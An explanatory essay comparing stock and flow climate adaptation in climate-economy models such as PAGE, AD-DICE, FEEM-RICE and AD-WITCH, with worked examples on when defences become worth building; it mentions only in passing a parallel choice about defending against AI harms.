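# Building climate defences early or responding to damage: stock and flow adaptation in climate-economy models, and the same choice for AI

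## What the models decide, and what stock and flow mean

Climate change causes damage through rising seas, heat, disease, poor harvests and strained water supplies. Governments, firms and households can respond in two ways. Mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions, which limits warming. Adaptation means reducing the damage that a given amount of warming does, for instance by raising a sea wall or treating people for heat illness.

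The wall costs money before it holds back any water, and then stands for decades. Treatment costs money in the summer when people fall ill, and that spending brings no benefit the next summer. Economists call the wall stock adaptation and the treatment flow adaptation. Since the late 2000s they have put one or both into climate-economy models, partly to work out when each should begin. AI developers and governments face a similar choice between building defences against harms from AI before the harms appear and responding once incidents reveal them.

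### How an integrated assessment model works

An integrated assessment model links an economy, its emissions, the climate and the resulting damage in one set of equations. One of the simplest is DICE, which William Nordhaus developed in the early 1990s. In *Modeling adaptation as a flow and stock decision with mitigation*, Felgenhauer and Webster (2013) added both stock and flow adaptation to DICE.

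The economy produces output, and production releases carbon dioxide. The gas builds up in the atmosphere and temperature follows, with a long delay. A damage function then turns temperature into lost output:

gross damage = a₁T + a₂T^a₃

Here T is the warming so far, and the modellers choose the three constants to match published estimates of damage. The exponent a₃ is normally above 1, so each further degree does more damage than the one before.

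Income is what remains of output after damage, the cost of mitigation and the cost of flow adaptation. Modellers use an imaginary planner, in practice a computer search routine, to divide it up. For each ten-year period, the planner sets how much people consume, how much goes into ordinary capital such as factories, what fraction of emissions to cut, and how much to spend on adaptation. It searches for the path that maximises total welfare, which is the logarithm of consumption, weighted by population, discounted and added up over time. The logarithm means that an extra dollar counts for less the richer people are. The planner sets the whole path at once, taking into account the temperature and damage in every later decade.

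In early models, the planner could not choose how much to adapt. The DICE damage function assumes that farmers and firms have already adjusted as far as is profitable, so its damage estimate already includes adaptation. *Adaptation in integrated assessment modeling* contrasts this implicit approach with models that make adaptation an explicit choice, and suggests that both may overstate what adaptation can achieve. If so, they also understate how much mitigation is worth doing.

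### Gross damage, residual damage and the cost of adapting

Agrawala, Bosello and colleagues (2011), in *Plan or React?*, define gross damage as the damage that climate change would do if nobody adjusted anything. Residual damage is what remains after people adapt, and adaptation cost is what they spend to get there. Take an economy with an income of 100 and gross damage of 4, and suppose that adaptation works as follows (the figures are invented):

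| Spent on adaptation | Residual damage | Spending plus residual damage | Share of gross damage avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 37.5% |
| 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 52.5% |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 60% |

The first half-unit of spending prevents 1.5 of damage, the next prevents 0.6, and the last prevents 0.3, which is less than it costs. Of these four options, the planner therefore chooses the third, spending one unit and accepting damage of 1.9, even though it could afford to prevent more. Agrawala and colleagues assume that returns fall in this way, arguing that people use the most effective measures first.

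Agrawala and colleagues use "net damage" for the third column (residual damage plus spending), but Felgenhauer and Webster use it for residual damage alone.

### Discounting and substitution

In the table, cost and benefit fall in the same year. With a sea wall they may be decades apart, so the planner needs a way to compare welfare across years. The pure rate of time preference is the rate at which a model discounts future welfare merely because it is later. At a constant 3% a year, welfare fifty years from now gets 23% of the weight of welfare today, and at 0.1% it gets 95%.

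Economists have long disagreed about this number. Nicholas Stern defends a rate near zero on ethical grounds, while Nordhaus and others reply that people do not behave as if their rate were that low. Bosello, Carraro and De Cian (2010), in *Climate Policy and the Optimal Balance between Mitigation, Adaptation and Unavoided Damage*, ran their model with starting rates of 3% and 0.1%, the second following Stern's review of climate economics.

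Future money is discounted at a higher rate than future welfare, because people in a growing economy will be richer and an extra dollar will matter less to them. Alan Manne, Robert Mendelsohn and Richard Richels give the arithmetic for their MERGE model in a workshop volume, Nakicenovic, Nordhaus and colleagues (1994), *Integrative Assessment of Mitigation, Impacts, and Adaptation to Climate Change*. With logarithmic welfare and steady growth, the return on capital equals the pure rate plus the growth rate, so a pure rate of 3% and growth of 2% give a return of 5%. At 5%, a wall that prevents $100 of damage fifty years from now is worth about $9 today. A high rate therefore lowers the present value of anything whose benefits come late, including long-lived walls and, even more so, mitigation.

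The other key number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, here a sea wall and emergency spending. At zero, the planner must use the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At very high values, the planner can swap one for the other freely. The threshold is 1, below which protection falls to zero if either input is missing.

Bosello and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between anticipatory and reactive adaptation at 0.9, and Felgenhauer and Webster set theirs at 2. In the first model, a region with no defensive capital therefore gets no protection from reactive spending, however much it spends. In the second, a region can protect itself with only one kind of adaptation, though less efficiently. Both teams chose these values rather than measuring them.

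### Stock and flow

Agrawala and colleagues distinguish stock from flow adaptation by when the costs and benefits occur. If both occur in the same period, the measure is a flow. If the benefits continue after the period in which the costs occur, it is a stock. Most of the examples below come from their paper and from Felgenhauer and Webster.

| | Stock | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| Coasts | Sea walls and barriers | Bringing in sand to replace what the sea takes from a beach |
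| Farming | Irrigation systems, refitted harvesting machines | Changed planting dates, more fertiliser, more water from existing canals |
| Health | Development of a new vaccine | Medicines, mosquito nets, help with buying air conditioners |
| Water | Reservoirs, levees, drains | Emergency response after each flood |

A stock can be knowledge as well as a physical structure. Felgenhauer and Webster count vaccine development and better forecasting as "soft" stock because the knowledge lasts. They describe flow adaptation as cheap and easy to adjust, but able to reduce damage only so far. Stock adaptation can reduce it further, but a city that has built a wall cannot get the money back or easily change the design.

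Most places need both stock and flow adaptation. A farmer can water more in a dry year only if an irrigation system is already in place. Both also work better where adaptive capacity is high, meaning that people have the institutions, skills, income and information to use them.

In the equations the difference comes down to a single line. Felgenhauer and Webster carry the stock forward like this:

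stock next decade = (1 − δ)¹⁰ × stock this decade + 10 × yearly investment

where δ is the share that wears out each year. At 2% a year, about 82% of a wall's protective value survives a decade. Flow adaptation has no such line. Its cost depends only on the protection it gives now, and every period starts again from zero.

The length of a model's time step affects which measures can count as durable. Felgenhauer and Webster use ten-year steps, and Bosello and colleagues use five-year steps. A mosquito net or an air conditioner may last for several summers, but if it wears out within one step, the model cannot represent it as durable.

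### Lasting a long time and deciding early

The literature often uses "stock" to mean "anticipatory" and "flow" to mean "reactive". The title of a working paper by de Bruin (2011), *Distinguishing Between Proactive (Stock) and Reactive (Flow) Adaptation*, equates the terms explicitly. Her slides for a talk, *Distinguishing between Proactive and Reactive Adaptation to Climate Change*, also label stock adaptation "anticipatory, planned, public" and flow adaptation "reactive, autonomous, private". This conflates how long a measure lasts with when somebody decides on it, whether anyone plans it centrally and who pays for it.

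Adaptation can be a stock or a flow whether people decide on it before or after damage occurs. A sea wall that a city builds after a flood is a stock, but the decision to build it is reactive, as it was when the Dutch began the Delta Works after the flood of 1953. A yearly vaccination budget is a flow because the health service has to fund it again every year, but the service sets it before anyone falls ill.

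The Caspian Sea is a messier case. The physicist Gueorgui Golitsyn describes it in the volume edited by Nakicenovic and colleagues, though he leaves open whether global warming played a part. The sea fell for decades, and in 1980 the Soviet government hastily dammed a bay on the eastern shore to stop water draining away. The dam was durable capital, built in response to harm the government had already seen. But the sea had reached its lowest level in 1977 and was rising again before the dam was finished. Golitsyn estimates that the dam added about 40 centimetres to a rise of 2 metres, which flooded roads, ports and basements. Turkmenistan later blew up the dam. Russian planners proposed hundreds of kilometres of dikes against the higher water, with most of the work to start in 1996, long after the damage had begun.

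The models distinguish the two kinds of adaptation by durability, plus a short build lag, since investment in one period adds to the stock in the next. The papers sometimes describe the distinction differently. Bosello and colleagues introduce anticipatory adaptation as capital that must be working when damage arrives, and reactive adaptation as a response that damage triggers. In their equations, however, the first is a stock that wears out and the second is mainly a yearly expense. They concede in a footnote that health spending can be preventive, and explain that they class it as reactive because their data cover the cost of treating disease.

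More fundamentally, the timing of decisions drops out because a planner who knows the damage of 2080 in advance never reacts to anything. It schedules its "reactive" spending for 2080 at the start, along with every sea wall. When such a model puts anticipatory adaptation before reactive adaptation, the result concerns long-lived and short-lived measures under perfect foresight. A government cannot use it to decide whether to wait for the first flood before ordering a sea wall.

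### PAGE: adaptation as a fixed scenario

Agrawala and colleagues credit Hope, Anderson and Wenman (1993), *Policy analysis of the greenhouse effect*, with the first integrated assessment model to include adaptation explicitly. The three developed the model, PAGE, for the European Commission. It covered four world regions from 1990 to 2100 and expressed more than 80 inputs as ranges of possible values, so every result was also a range.

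In PAGE, each sector can tolerate some warming without harm, and damage grows with each degree above that limit. Adaptation can raise the limit by increasing the rate or the total amount of warming the sector can tolerate. It can also reduce the damage from warming above the limit.

Hope and colleagues compared a package with no adaptation to one in which work on sea walls, water management and land-use planning starts in the near future. They assumed this work would make 2°C of warming harmless in every sector by 2000, and by 2050 would remove up to 90% of the damage from any warming beyond 2°C (50% for farming in developing countries).

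In the text that Nakicenovic and colleagues reprinted, the adaptation programme cost about half a trillion ECU and reduced the average estimate of worldwide economic damage to 2100, discounted at 5% a year, from 18.1 trillion to about 0.3 trillion. (The ECU, the European Currency Unit, was worth roughly a dollar.) Aggressive emission cuts cost 2.7 trillion and prevented 2 trillion of damage.

Most of that gap comes from the assumptions. Assuming that a few years of work can make 2°C of warming harmless makes adaptation look like very good value, and Agrawala and colleagues call the cost and effectiveness figures "rather unrealistic". Hope kept developing the model, and *The PAGE09 integrated assessment model* (Hope, 2011) describes a version with eight regions that still calculates the costs of adaptation policies.

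Even with better data, the 1993 exercise could not have shown when adaptation should start. PAGE's developers state that "there is no optimization in PAGE": the user specifies a policy and the model calculates the consequences. Finding the best starting date therefore requires comparing different dates, but Hope and colleagues compared a programme that starts soon with no programme at all. They concluded that work should begin as soon as possible, although their runs support only the claim that adapting is better than never adapting.

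The paper's figures do not show when the programme should start. Of the 18.1 trillion in damage, only 1.1 trillion occurred before 2011. A programme that took effect in 2011 would have allowed at most that much more damage, and it would have postponed some of the cost. Whether the delay was worth it depends on how much of the half-trillion cost fell in those early years, and none of the published runs tested it. The paper lists different time scales for adaptation among the model's future uses. A model can produce a start date only if the planner chooses the amount of adaptation in each period.

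## 2007–2008: a flow model says adapt now, a stock model says adapt later

The first two models in which the planner chooses how much to adapt appeared within about a year of each other, and they differ on when adaptation should begin. *AD-DICE* (de Bruin, Dellink and Tol, 2007), a working paper that reached a journal in 2009, treats adaptation as a flow, and its planner adapts from the first decade. *Adaptation, Mitigation and “Green” R&D to Combat Global Climate Change* (Bosello, 2008) treats it as a stock, and its planner has no defences in place until about 2040. Both planners, however, start cutting emissions early.

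### AD-DICE: a fresh choice every decade

De Bruin, Dellink and Tol split the damage in DICE, which already allows for adaptation, into residual damage and adaptation cost, and let the planner choose P, the share of gross damage to prevent:

residual damage = gross damage × (1 − P)

adaptation cost = 0.115 × P^3.6

All three amounts are shares of output. Because of the exponent of 3.6, each further step of protection costs more than the one before. De Bruin and colleagues chose the constants so that residual damage and adaptation cost add up to the damage in DICE. They also required adaptation at 2.3°C of warming to prevent between 30% and 80% of gross damage and to cost between 0.1% and 0.5% of output, ranges they took from earlier studies.

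Because a flow does not carry over, skipping a decade costs the planner only that decade's benefit, and the problem breaks up into separate decades. In each one, the planner picks the P at which the last bit of protection costs as much as the damage it prevents:

0.115 × 3.6 × P^2.6 = gross damage

The published constants give these answers:

| Warming since 1900 | Gross damage (% of output) | Best share to prevent | Adaptation cost (% of output) |
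|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5°C | 0.11 | 10% | 0.003 |
| 1.5°C | 0.77 | 22% | 0.05 |
| 2.3°C | 1.86 | 30% | 0.16 |

Adaptation starts at once because the first step is almost free. When P is zero, the left side of the equation is zero too, so even slight damage justifies a little protection. Over the whole run, the planner prevents 9% to 45% of gross damage, with an average of 33%.

Adaptation reduces climate costs more than mitigation does until 2100, after which mitigation reduces them more. The planner also starts mitigating at once, but this brings little benefit for about 60 years because the energy system, the carbon cycle and the climate all respond slowly. Compared with doing nothing, adaptation alone raises the model's measure of welfare by 3.15%, mitigation alone by 2.21%, and the two together by 4.08%.

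There is little evidence for the early decades. The cost ranges apply at 2.3°C, which the model reaches only after 130 years, and the results before then depend on the shape of a curve that nobody had measured at low levels of warming. In an appendix, de Bruin and colleagues fit a differently shaped curve to the same information. With its constants, the planner still prevents 30% of gross damage at 2.3°C, but only about 3% at 0.5°C, compared with 10% on the main curve. They found that the ranking of policies stayed the same, but the amount of adaptation worth doing at the start depends heavily on which curve is used.

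### FEEM-RICE: building up defensive capital

Francesco Bosello worked with FEEM-RICE, a model from an Italian research institute, the Fondazione Eni Enrico Mattei. It is based on RICE, the regional version of DICE, and divides the world into six regions. A single planner maximises their combined welfare. Bosello added a stock of defensive capital for each region:

stock next period = (1 − δ) × stock this period + investment this period

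He gives no value for the wear rate δ. The stock starts at zero in 1990 because he assumes nobody had begun planned climate adaptation before then. Defensive capital produces no goods and only reduces climate damage. The model divides that damage by e^stock, so each additional unit of stock prevents less damage than the one before.

When mitigation and adaptation are both available, but research is not a separate choice, the planner reduces discounted damage as follows:

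| Year | Reduction due to mitigation | Reduction due to adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1.1% | 0% |
| 2040 | 1.8% | 6.8% |
| 2050 | 2.4% | 16.3% |
| 2100 | 3.3% | 52.1% |

Bosello concludes that mitigation should start in 2010, while adaptation should wait until damage is substantial, from 2040. In his test of how adaptation investment responds to extra mitigation, investment first appears in 2030, so the planner evidently pays in 2030 for defences that work in 2040.

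Mitigation comes first, but the planner spends far more on adaptation. By 2100, the planner has spent about $9 billion on mitigation and $1,530 billion on adaptation, in discounted 1990 dollars. Being able to adapt also lowers the rate of emission cuts, by 25% in 2000 and by 80% in 2100. In the decades when mitigation is the only thing reducing damage, it reduces damage by about 1%.

Bosello gives three reasons for the timing. The climate responds slowly, so mitigation has to begin long before its benefits arrive, whereas adaptation works soon after people pay for it. Damage is also low at first, so early defences would prevent little. Finally, he argues that adaptation reduces output for many years because it takes money away from ordinary investment, while mitigation reduces output only in the year it happens. This would make adaptation the more expensive choice early on, when capital is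 scarce.

The slow climate explains why mitigation should start early, but not why adaptation should wait, because AD-DICE has the same slow climate and its planner adapts immediately. The argument about lost production is doubtful. In FEEM-RICE, income can go to consumption, factories or defences, and a planner on the best path values the last dollar equally in each use. Losing a dollar to mitigation therefore reduces welfare as much as spending a dollar on a sea wall. Scarce capital still matters because factories earn high returns, which a wall has to match. The main remaining reason to wait is that early damage is low relative to the cost of owning defences.

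### When a stock becomes worth building

The rule for weighing that cost follows from *Balancing Expenditures on Mitigation of and Adaptation to Climate Change*, a 2007 paper by the World Bank economists Lecocq and Shalizi. In their model, a planner chooses mitigation, proactive adaptation and reactive adaptation for every sector and region to minimise the total cost of climate change. They solve the model algebraically and do not run it on data.

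They admit that the line between proactive and reactive adaptation is hard to draw. After a heat wave killed more than 11,000 people in France in August 2003, the country set up a national alert system, which was both a response to that heat wave and a way to prepare for later ones.

In their equations, reactive spending reduces damage in the same period, so the planner increases it until the last dollar prevents one dollar of damage now, as in AD-DICE. Proactive spending reduces damage in later periods, so the planner increases it until the last dollar prevents future damage with a discounted value of one dollar, summed over all the sectors and regions it protects.

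The rule for proactive spending leads to a start date once the planner compares building this year with building next year. Waiting a year saves a year's interest on the price and a year's wear, but gives up the damage the defence would have averted that year. While damage is growing, the planner should therefore wait until:

damage averted per year = (interest rate + wear rate) × price

The right-hand side is the yearly cost of holding the defence. If the defence takes time to build, work has to start that much earlier.

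Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A sea wall costs 100, interest is 5% a year, and a tenth of the wall wears out each year, so holding it costs 15 a year. Today it would avert damage of 3 a year, and that amount grows by 4% a year. It reaches 15 after about 41 years:

ln(15 ÷ 3) ÷ ln(1.04) ≈ 41

If the wall takes five years to build, work should start in about year 36, ignoring interest during construction. Changing one number at a time moves the date:

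| | Yearly holding cost | Worth having from year | Start building in year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 15 | 41 | 36 |
| Wall averts 6 a year today, not 3 | 15 | 23 | 18 |
| Interest of 1%, not 5% | 11 | 33 | 28 |
| Wear of 2%, not 10% | 7 | 22 | 17 |

An ordinary cost-benefit test could easily get this wrong. Suppose the city keeps the wall in repair forever. At 5% interest, the price plus all future repairs has a present value of 300, the same as the damage a wall finished today would avert. Having the wall now therefore breaks even, and it would pass the test if it averted slightly more damage. But having it from year 41 instead brings a net gain of about 160 in today's money. Building now can be better than never building and still be worse than building later. The 1993 PAGE runs did not test this possibility.

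Flow adaptation needs no lead time. Suppose the city could hire pumps for 15 a year that protect it as well as the wall does. It would start hiring them in year 41, when they first prevent 15 a year in damage, and would have nothing to decide in year 36. When damage grows at 4% a year, it is easy to see the threshold coming five years ahead, but a fast-growing harm could reach it before a defence was built.

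Flow spending needs money when damage happens. Lecocq and Shalizi point out that a poor country may not have it, especially if the disaster has also cut its tax revenue. They suggest a rainy-day fund, which the government builds up in advance and can spend wherever the damage occurs. A wall protects only one place, so it loses some of its advantage when nobody knows where the damage will be.

They also argue that prevention often costs less than coping afterwards, which probably makes proactive adaptation the priority today. But lower cost alone does not determine when to adapt. Even a sea wall that is much cheaper than repairing the damage may be worth postponing while the damage is small.

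### Why the two models disagree

Bosello attributes the different timing to his treatment of adaptation as a stock, and he and his colleagues repeat this explanation in their 2010 paper. The sea wall example is evidence against it. The city starts work on the wall five years before it would start hiring equally good pumps at the same yearly cost. Durability also lowers the yearly cost of protection, which brings the start date forward. If the wall washed away every year, protection would cost 105 a year and would not be worth having until about year 91.

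A more likely cause is how the cost of the first small step compares with its benefit. In AD-DICE that step costs almost nothing, so the planner always takes it. In FEEM-RICE, the first unit of defensive capital has a real cost and a limited benefit. While damage is low, the cost exceeds the benefit, so the planner builds nothing. This need not depend on durability. Either kind of adaptation, flow or stock, would start at once if its first step were nearly free, and late if that step were expensive.

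Lecocq and Shalizi ruled out a late start by assumption. In their model, the first dollar of each kind of adaptation is enormously valuable, so the planner always buys some of both. They say they did this to avoid solutions in which the best amount is zero, as it is for the first few decades in Bosello's model.

Adaptation also means different things in the two models. AD-DICE includes every adjustment that reduces damage, including those farmers and households make for themselves, and it starts with some adaptation already in place because its constants are fitted to DICE. Bosello's stock in FEEM-RICE covers only a planned programme, such as coastal defences, and starts at zero. A farmer's change of planting dates in 2010 would count as adaptation in AD-DICE but add nothing to the stock in FEEM-RICE. The two results are compatible to that extent, because people can make cheap adjustments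 now while governments wait to build expensive defences.

Bosello also assumed higher costs. He required adaptation to cost at least 0.15% of world output in 2050, when his model reaches about 1.5°C of warming. In AD-DICE the planner spends about a third of that at 1.5°C. Higher costs delay adaptation whether it is modelled as a stock or a flow.

Treating adaptation as a stock does change how the planner responds to the discount rate. When Bosello lowered the rate from 4% towards 1%, the planner built more defensive capital and built it earlier, much as the city does when interest falls to 1%. When de Bruin and colleagues lowered theirs from 3% to 1.5%, the planner adapted less. Flow adaptation reduces damage in the decade when the planner buys it, so discounting has no direct effect on the choice. The planner adapts less because a lower rate leads it to cut emissions more, which leaves less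 damage to adapt to.

After 2040, adaptation accounts for most of the avoided damage in both models for the rest of the century. In AD-DICE, mitigation then becomes the larger contributor, but Bosello's published results stop in 2100, too early to show whether the same shift occurs. In both models, adaptation also reduces the need for mitigation far more than mitigation reduces the need for adaptation. In FEEM-RICE, 10% more adaptation investment lowers emission cuts by about 1% at the start of the century and 7% by 2090, while 10% more mitigation lowers adaptation investment by less than 1%. Because the early effect is small, Bosello concludes that the prospect of adapting later does not justify delaying mitigation.

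The year 2040 is much less certain than the order. When Bosello doubled the damage, adaptation came one decade earlier, and when he tripled it, two. His rule was to adapt when damage appears, and because the world was already suffering some, he called for adaptation plans immediately rather than advising governments to wait until 2040.

Neither paper isolates the effect of durability. Bosello could have come close by setting δ to 1, so that defensive capital lasted only one period, and comparing the start dates. He reports no such run, though he tested different levels of damage, discount rates, mitigation costs and adaptation effectiveness. De Bruin later included both stock and flow adaptation in a new version of AD-DICE, which allows a comparison within one model.

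## 2009–2010: AD-WITCH puts defensive capital, reactive spending and research in one model

De Bruin and colleagues had modelled adaptation only as a flow, and Bosello only as a stock. In 2010, Bosello and colleagues combined the two and added research on adaptation. Their model, AD-WITCH, extended WITCH (World Induced Technical Change Hybrid), which the Fondazione Eni Enrico Mattei had built to study energy and innovation. Bosello, Carraro and De Cian had presented the same structure at a seminar in February 2009, in *The Optimal Timing and Investment Size of Mitigation and Adaptation Strategies*. *An Analysis of Adaptation as a Response to Climate Change* (Carraro, Bosello and De Cian, 2009) followed as a working paper that year.

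WITCH divides the world into twelve regions and runs to 2100 in five-year steps. The planner invests in energy technologies such as gas, nuclear, wind and solar power, and emissions depend on how much fossil fuel each region burns. In DICE, the planner picks a fraction of emissions to cut. Modellers can run WITCH with each region pursuing its own interest or with one planner maximising global welfare. Bosello and colleagues use the single planner, so their spending paths assume full cooperation between countries.

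### From warming to lost output

Three equations connect warming to income:

G = θ₁T + θ₂T^γ

D = G ÷ (1 + A)

net output = output before damage ÷ (1 + D)

T is warming, G is the gross damage rate, A is the total amount of adaptation and D is the damage rate that remains. The exponent γ is above 1, as in DICE.

With no adaptation, a region with output of 100 and a gross damage rate of 0.04 has net output of 100 ÷ 1.04, or about 96.2. If A is 1, the damage rate halves to 0.02 and net output rises to about 98.0. A second unit of adaptation lowers the damage rate only to 0.013. Each unit therefore achieves less than the one before, and no amount of adaptation can remove all the damage.

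The original WITCH damage function, like the one in DICE, already included the cost of adapting. Bosello and colleagues moved that cost from the damage function to the budget, and then had to choose new values for the θs.

### How the three kinds of adaptation combine

The planner produces A in two stages, which economists call nests. The upper nest combines defensive capital, K, with reactive adaptation, R:

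A = a × (α₁K^ρ + α₂R^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The lower nest produces reactive adaptation from yearly spending, E, and a stock of adaptation knowledge, N:

R = b × (β₁N^φ + β₂E^φ)^(1/φ)

The αs and βs are weights, and a and b set the scale. The exponents ρ and φ each equal 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution in the relevant nest. Bosello and colleagues set σ at 0.9 in the upper nest and 1.4 in the lower one, so ρ is about −0.11 and φ is about 0.29.

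Defensive capital and knowledge both carry over from one period to the next:

K = (1 − δ) × K last period + investment in defences

N = (1 − δ) × N last period + investment in adaptation research

Yearly spending has no such equation. All three kinds of adaptation draw on the same income as everything else:

net output = consumption + ordinary investment + energy research + investment in energy technologies + reactive spending + investment in defences + investment in adaptation research

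In the printed equation for defensive capital, the investment and the new stock have the same date, so a wall would protect people in the same period they pay for it. The text, however, describes a construction lag of at most one five-year step. In *Market and Policy Driven Adaptation to Climate Change* (2012), a revision of a 2009 paper, Bosello, Carraro and De Cian state that defensive investment takes five years to start reducing damage, though according to a footnote in the 2010 paper, coastal works can take decades.

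The 2010 paper gives no value for the wear rate δ. *Adaptation Can Help Mitigation*, by Bosello, Carraro and De Cian, uses a later version of the model that replaces research with adaptive capacity. It sets the rate for defensive capital at 10% a year, the same as for ordinary capital. At that rate, a defence loses half its value in less than seven years, which may suit pumps and drains but is very fast for a sea wall. Fast wear also makes waiting more attractive, as in the sea wall example.

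### Why the planner can start at zero

As in FEEM-RICE, even the first unit of adaptation has a real cost, so the planner buys none while damage is low. In both nests, doubling every input doubles the output, so the price per unit of A stays roughly constant.

Suppose a unit of A costs $10 billion a year (an invented figure) and gross damage is 1% of output. For small amounts of damage, the best choice is approximately:

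A = √(gross damage in dollars ÷ cost per unit) − 1

Suppose the climate is the same in two economies. When output is $1 trillion, gross damage is $10 billion and the best A is zero. When output is $4 trillion, gross damage is $40 billion and the best A is 1, so the planner prevents half the damage because there is more to protect.

Growth has this effect because a given dollar amount of adaptation in AD-WITCH prevents a given share of the damage. Agrawala and colleagues defend this with the example of a dyke, which protects more wealth as the town behind it grows richer. They also see merit in AD-DICE's opposite assumption, that the cost of adaptation rises with output because building gets more expensive. In AD-DICE, growth alone therefore gives the planner no reason to adapt more.

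Although AD-WITCH includes flow adaptation, it is closer in this respect to Bosello's earlier stock model. So its late start to adaptation again does not prove that long-lived defences should be delayed.

### Why research belongs to the reactive branch

Research looks like preparation, and Bosello and colleagues call it "a peculiar form of anticipatory adaptation". They still place it in the reactive branch because they expected it to contribute most in farming and health care, where they class adaptation as reactive. For example, a drought-resistant seed helps a farmer choosing what to plant this year, and a new drug helps a doctor treating this year's patients.

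In the model, the planner builds up knowledge in advance and uses it through yearly spending, but research can never make a sea wall cheaper or stronger. In a footnote to the 2012 revision, Bosello and colleagues acknowledge that research could also improve proactive measures, and they explain that most of the research they consider concerns health and farming. The 2010 paper gives weather-warning technology as an example of adaptation research, but the team's list of measures counts a warning system as defensive capital, which research cannot improve in the model's equations.

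The data on research were also poor. The 2012 revision lists adaptation costs by region, and the figures for adaptation research and for treating climate-related disease agree to the nearest $0.1 billion in all twelve regions (both are $2.9 billion for the United States, for example), so they are unlikely to be independent estimates. Both figures round to zero for sub-Saharan Africa, even though the team's damage estimates, taken from a 2000 book by Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, put health damage in Africa at 3% of output. A planner fitted to such figures will spend little on research, regardless of how effective research could be.

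### What an elasticity of 0.9 assumes

Bosello and colleagues call 0.9 a "neutral choice" because the literature supports treating the two inputs either as substitutes or as complements. But the literature they cite is about whether cutting emissions can replace adapting to warming, which is weak evidence on whether emergency spending can replace a sea wall.

The number matters most when one input is scarce. Suppose the two inputs have equal weights of 0.5 and the scale factor is 1. A region with one unit of defensive capital and one of reactive adaptation gets total adaptation of 1 at any elasticity. Now keep the total at two units but make nearly all of it reactive, with capital of 0.1 and reactive adaptation of 1.9:

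A = (0.5 × 0.1^(−0.111) + 0.5 × 1.9^(−0.111))^(−9) ≈ 0.39

The region avoids 28% of gross damage instead of 50%. With no capital at all, 0.1 becomes zero, zero to a negative power is infinite, and A falls to zero. The same three mixes at higher elasticities give:

| Defensive capital | Reactive adaptation | A at 0.9 | A at 1.2 | A at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
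| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

A result of zero is implausible for heat illness, since a hospital can treat patients in a city without flood defences. It may be closer to the truth for a city below sea level, but a single elasticity has to cover both cases.

The formula is symmetrical, so defensive capital without reactive adaptation also achieves nothing. The bias towards building early comes from combining the low elasticity with the build lag. A region can buy reactive adaptation at once but has to wait for defensive capital, so any region that wants protection in 2050 must have invested by 2045. These assumptions make some advance building necessary before anyone runs the model.

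De Cian and Ferranna (2012), in *Including adaptive capacity in the WITCH model*, later raised the elasticity to 1.2. They describe stock and flow adaptation as substitutes and say that they had no empirical estimates to work from. An elasticity above 1 means that neither input is essential, but with equal weights the change has little effect. Reactive adaptation on its own now yields 0.03 instead of nothing, as the bottom row of the table shows. If reactive adaptation had a weight of 0.8, it would yield about 0.52, but De Cian and Ferranna publish weights for flow adaptation of between 0.4 and 0.6 in every region, so equal weights are a fair illustration. With equal weights and Felgenhauer and Webster's elasticity of 2, reactive adaptation on its own yields 0.50.

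A planner with perfect foresight never ends up in the bottom row. At all three elasticities, the first bit of capital is so valuable alongside reactive adaptation that a planner who wants any protection buys both. For that planner, the elasticity mainly affects how the mix responds to prices. At 1, the planner would divide the yearly cost of protection between capital and reactive adaptation in fixed shares, whatever each cost. At 0.9, the shares are almost fixed, and doubling the cost of holding capital raises the ratio of spending on capital to spending on reactive adaptation by only 7%. At 2, the same price change would halve the ratio. The weights, which the modellers choose to fit their data, therefore largely determine how much of the adaptation budget goes to defences.

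Bosello and colleagues justify the elasticity of 1.4 in the lower nest by arguing that more research reduces the spending needed for a given level of protection. That is true at any elasticity above zero, so it does not show that the value should be above 1. A value above 1 also means that knowledge gives some protection when nobody spends anything on using it, as if a vaccine still in the laboratory could prevent disease. A value below 1 would avoid this, but reactive spending would then achieve nothing without research, which is no more realistic. A more natural formula would let knowledge multiply the effect of spending, so that treatment works without new research but works better with it.

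Bosello and colleagues say that nests of this kind make it easy to try other assumptions, and they promise such tests in their appendix. The sensitivity tests reported in the 2010 paper instead vary the size of damage and the discount rate.

### Fitting the model to twelve regions

The team chose the remaining numbers so that the model would match published estimates at one point, 2.5°C of warming, which it reaches in about 2060. They collected the cost of adaptation, the share of damage it avoids and the total cost of climate change for each region. These are the figures for three of the regions, with costs and damage as a percentage of output:

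| | United States | Western Europe | South Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation cost, published estimates | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Adaptation cost, AD-WITCH | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| Share of damage avoided, published estimates | 25% | 20% | 19% |
| Share of damage avoided, AD-WITCH | 23% | 26% | 8% |
| Residual damage, AD-WITCH | 0.29 | 1.20 | 4.85 |
| Residual damage plus adaptation cost, AD-WITCH | 0.44 | 1.58 | 5.51 |
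| The same total, Nordhaus and Boyer | 0.45 | 2.84 | 4.93 |

The model matches the published estimates well for the United States. In Western Europe, its adaptation costs are nearly twice the published estimate, while its total cost of climate change is little more than half of Nordhaus and Boyer's. The team could not correct one error without worsening the other, because lowering adaptation spending in the model would have required lowering damage, which was already too low. In South Asia, the model's planner spends more on adaptation than the estimates suggest and avoids less than half as much of the damage.

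The table also shows that the planner is paying for future protection. In the United States, adaptation avoids 23% of damage and leaves residual damage of 0.29% of output, which implies gross damage of about 0.38%. Adaptation therefore prevents damage of about 0.09% of output and costs 0.15%. By the same calculation, adaptation costs more than the year's benefit in eight of the twelve regions. This would not make sense if all adaptation were a flow, but it does if part of the money goes into defences that will prevent more damage in later decades.

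Regions that gain from warming posed a different difficulty. Published studies suggested that moderate warming would benefit the transition economies (Russia and other former communist countries), mainly through better harvests and lower heating bills, but that these countries would still spend 0.40% of output on adaptation. AD-WITCH has only one damage figure per region, and its planner spends nothing on adaptation where that figure is a gain. A real government might well protect a port from flooding even if warming helped the country's farmers.

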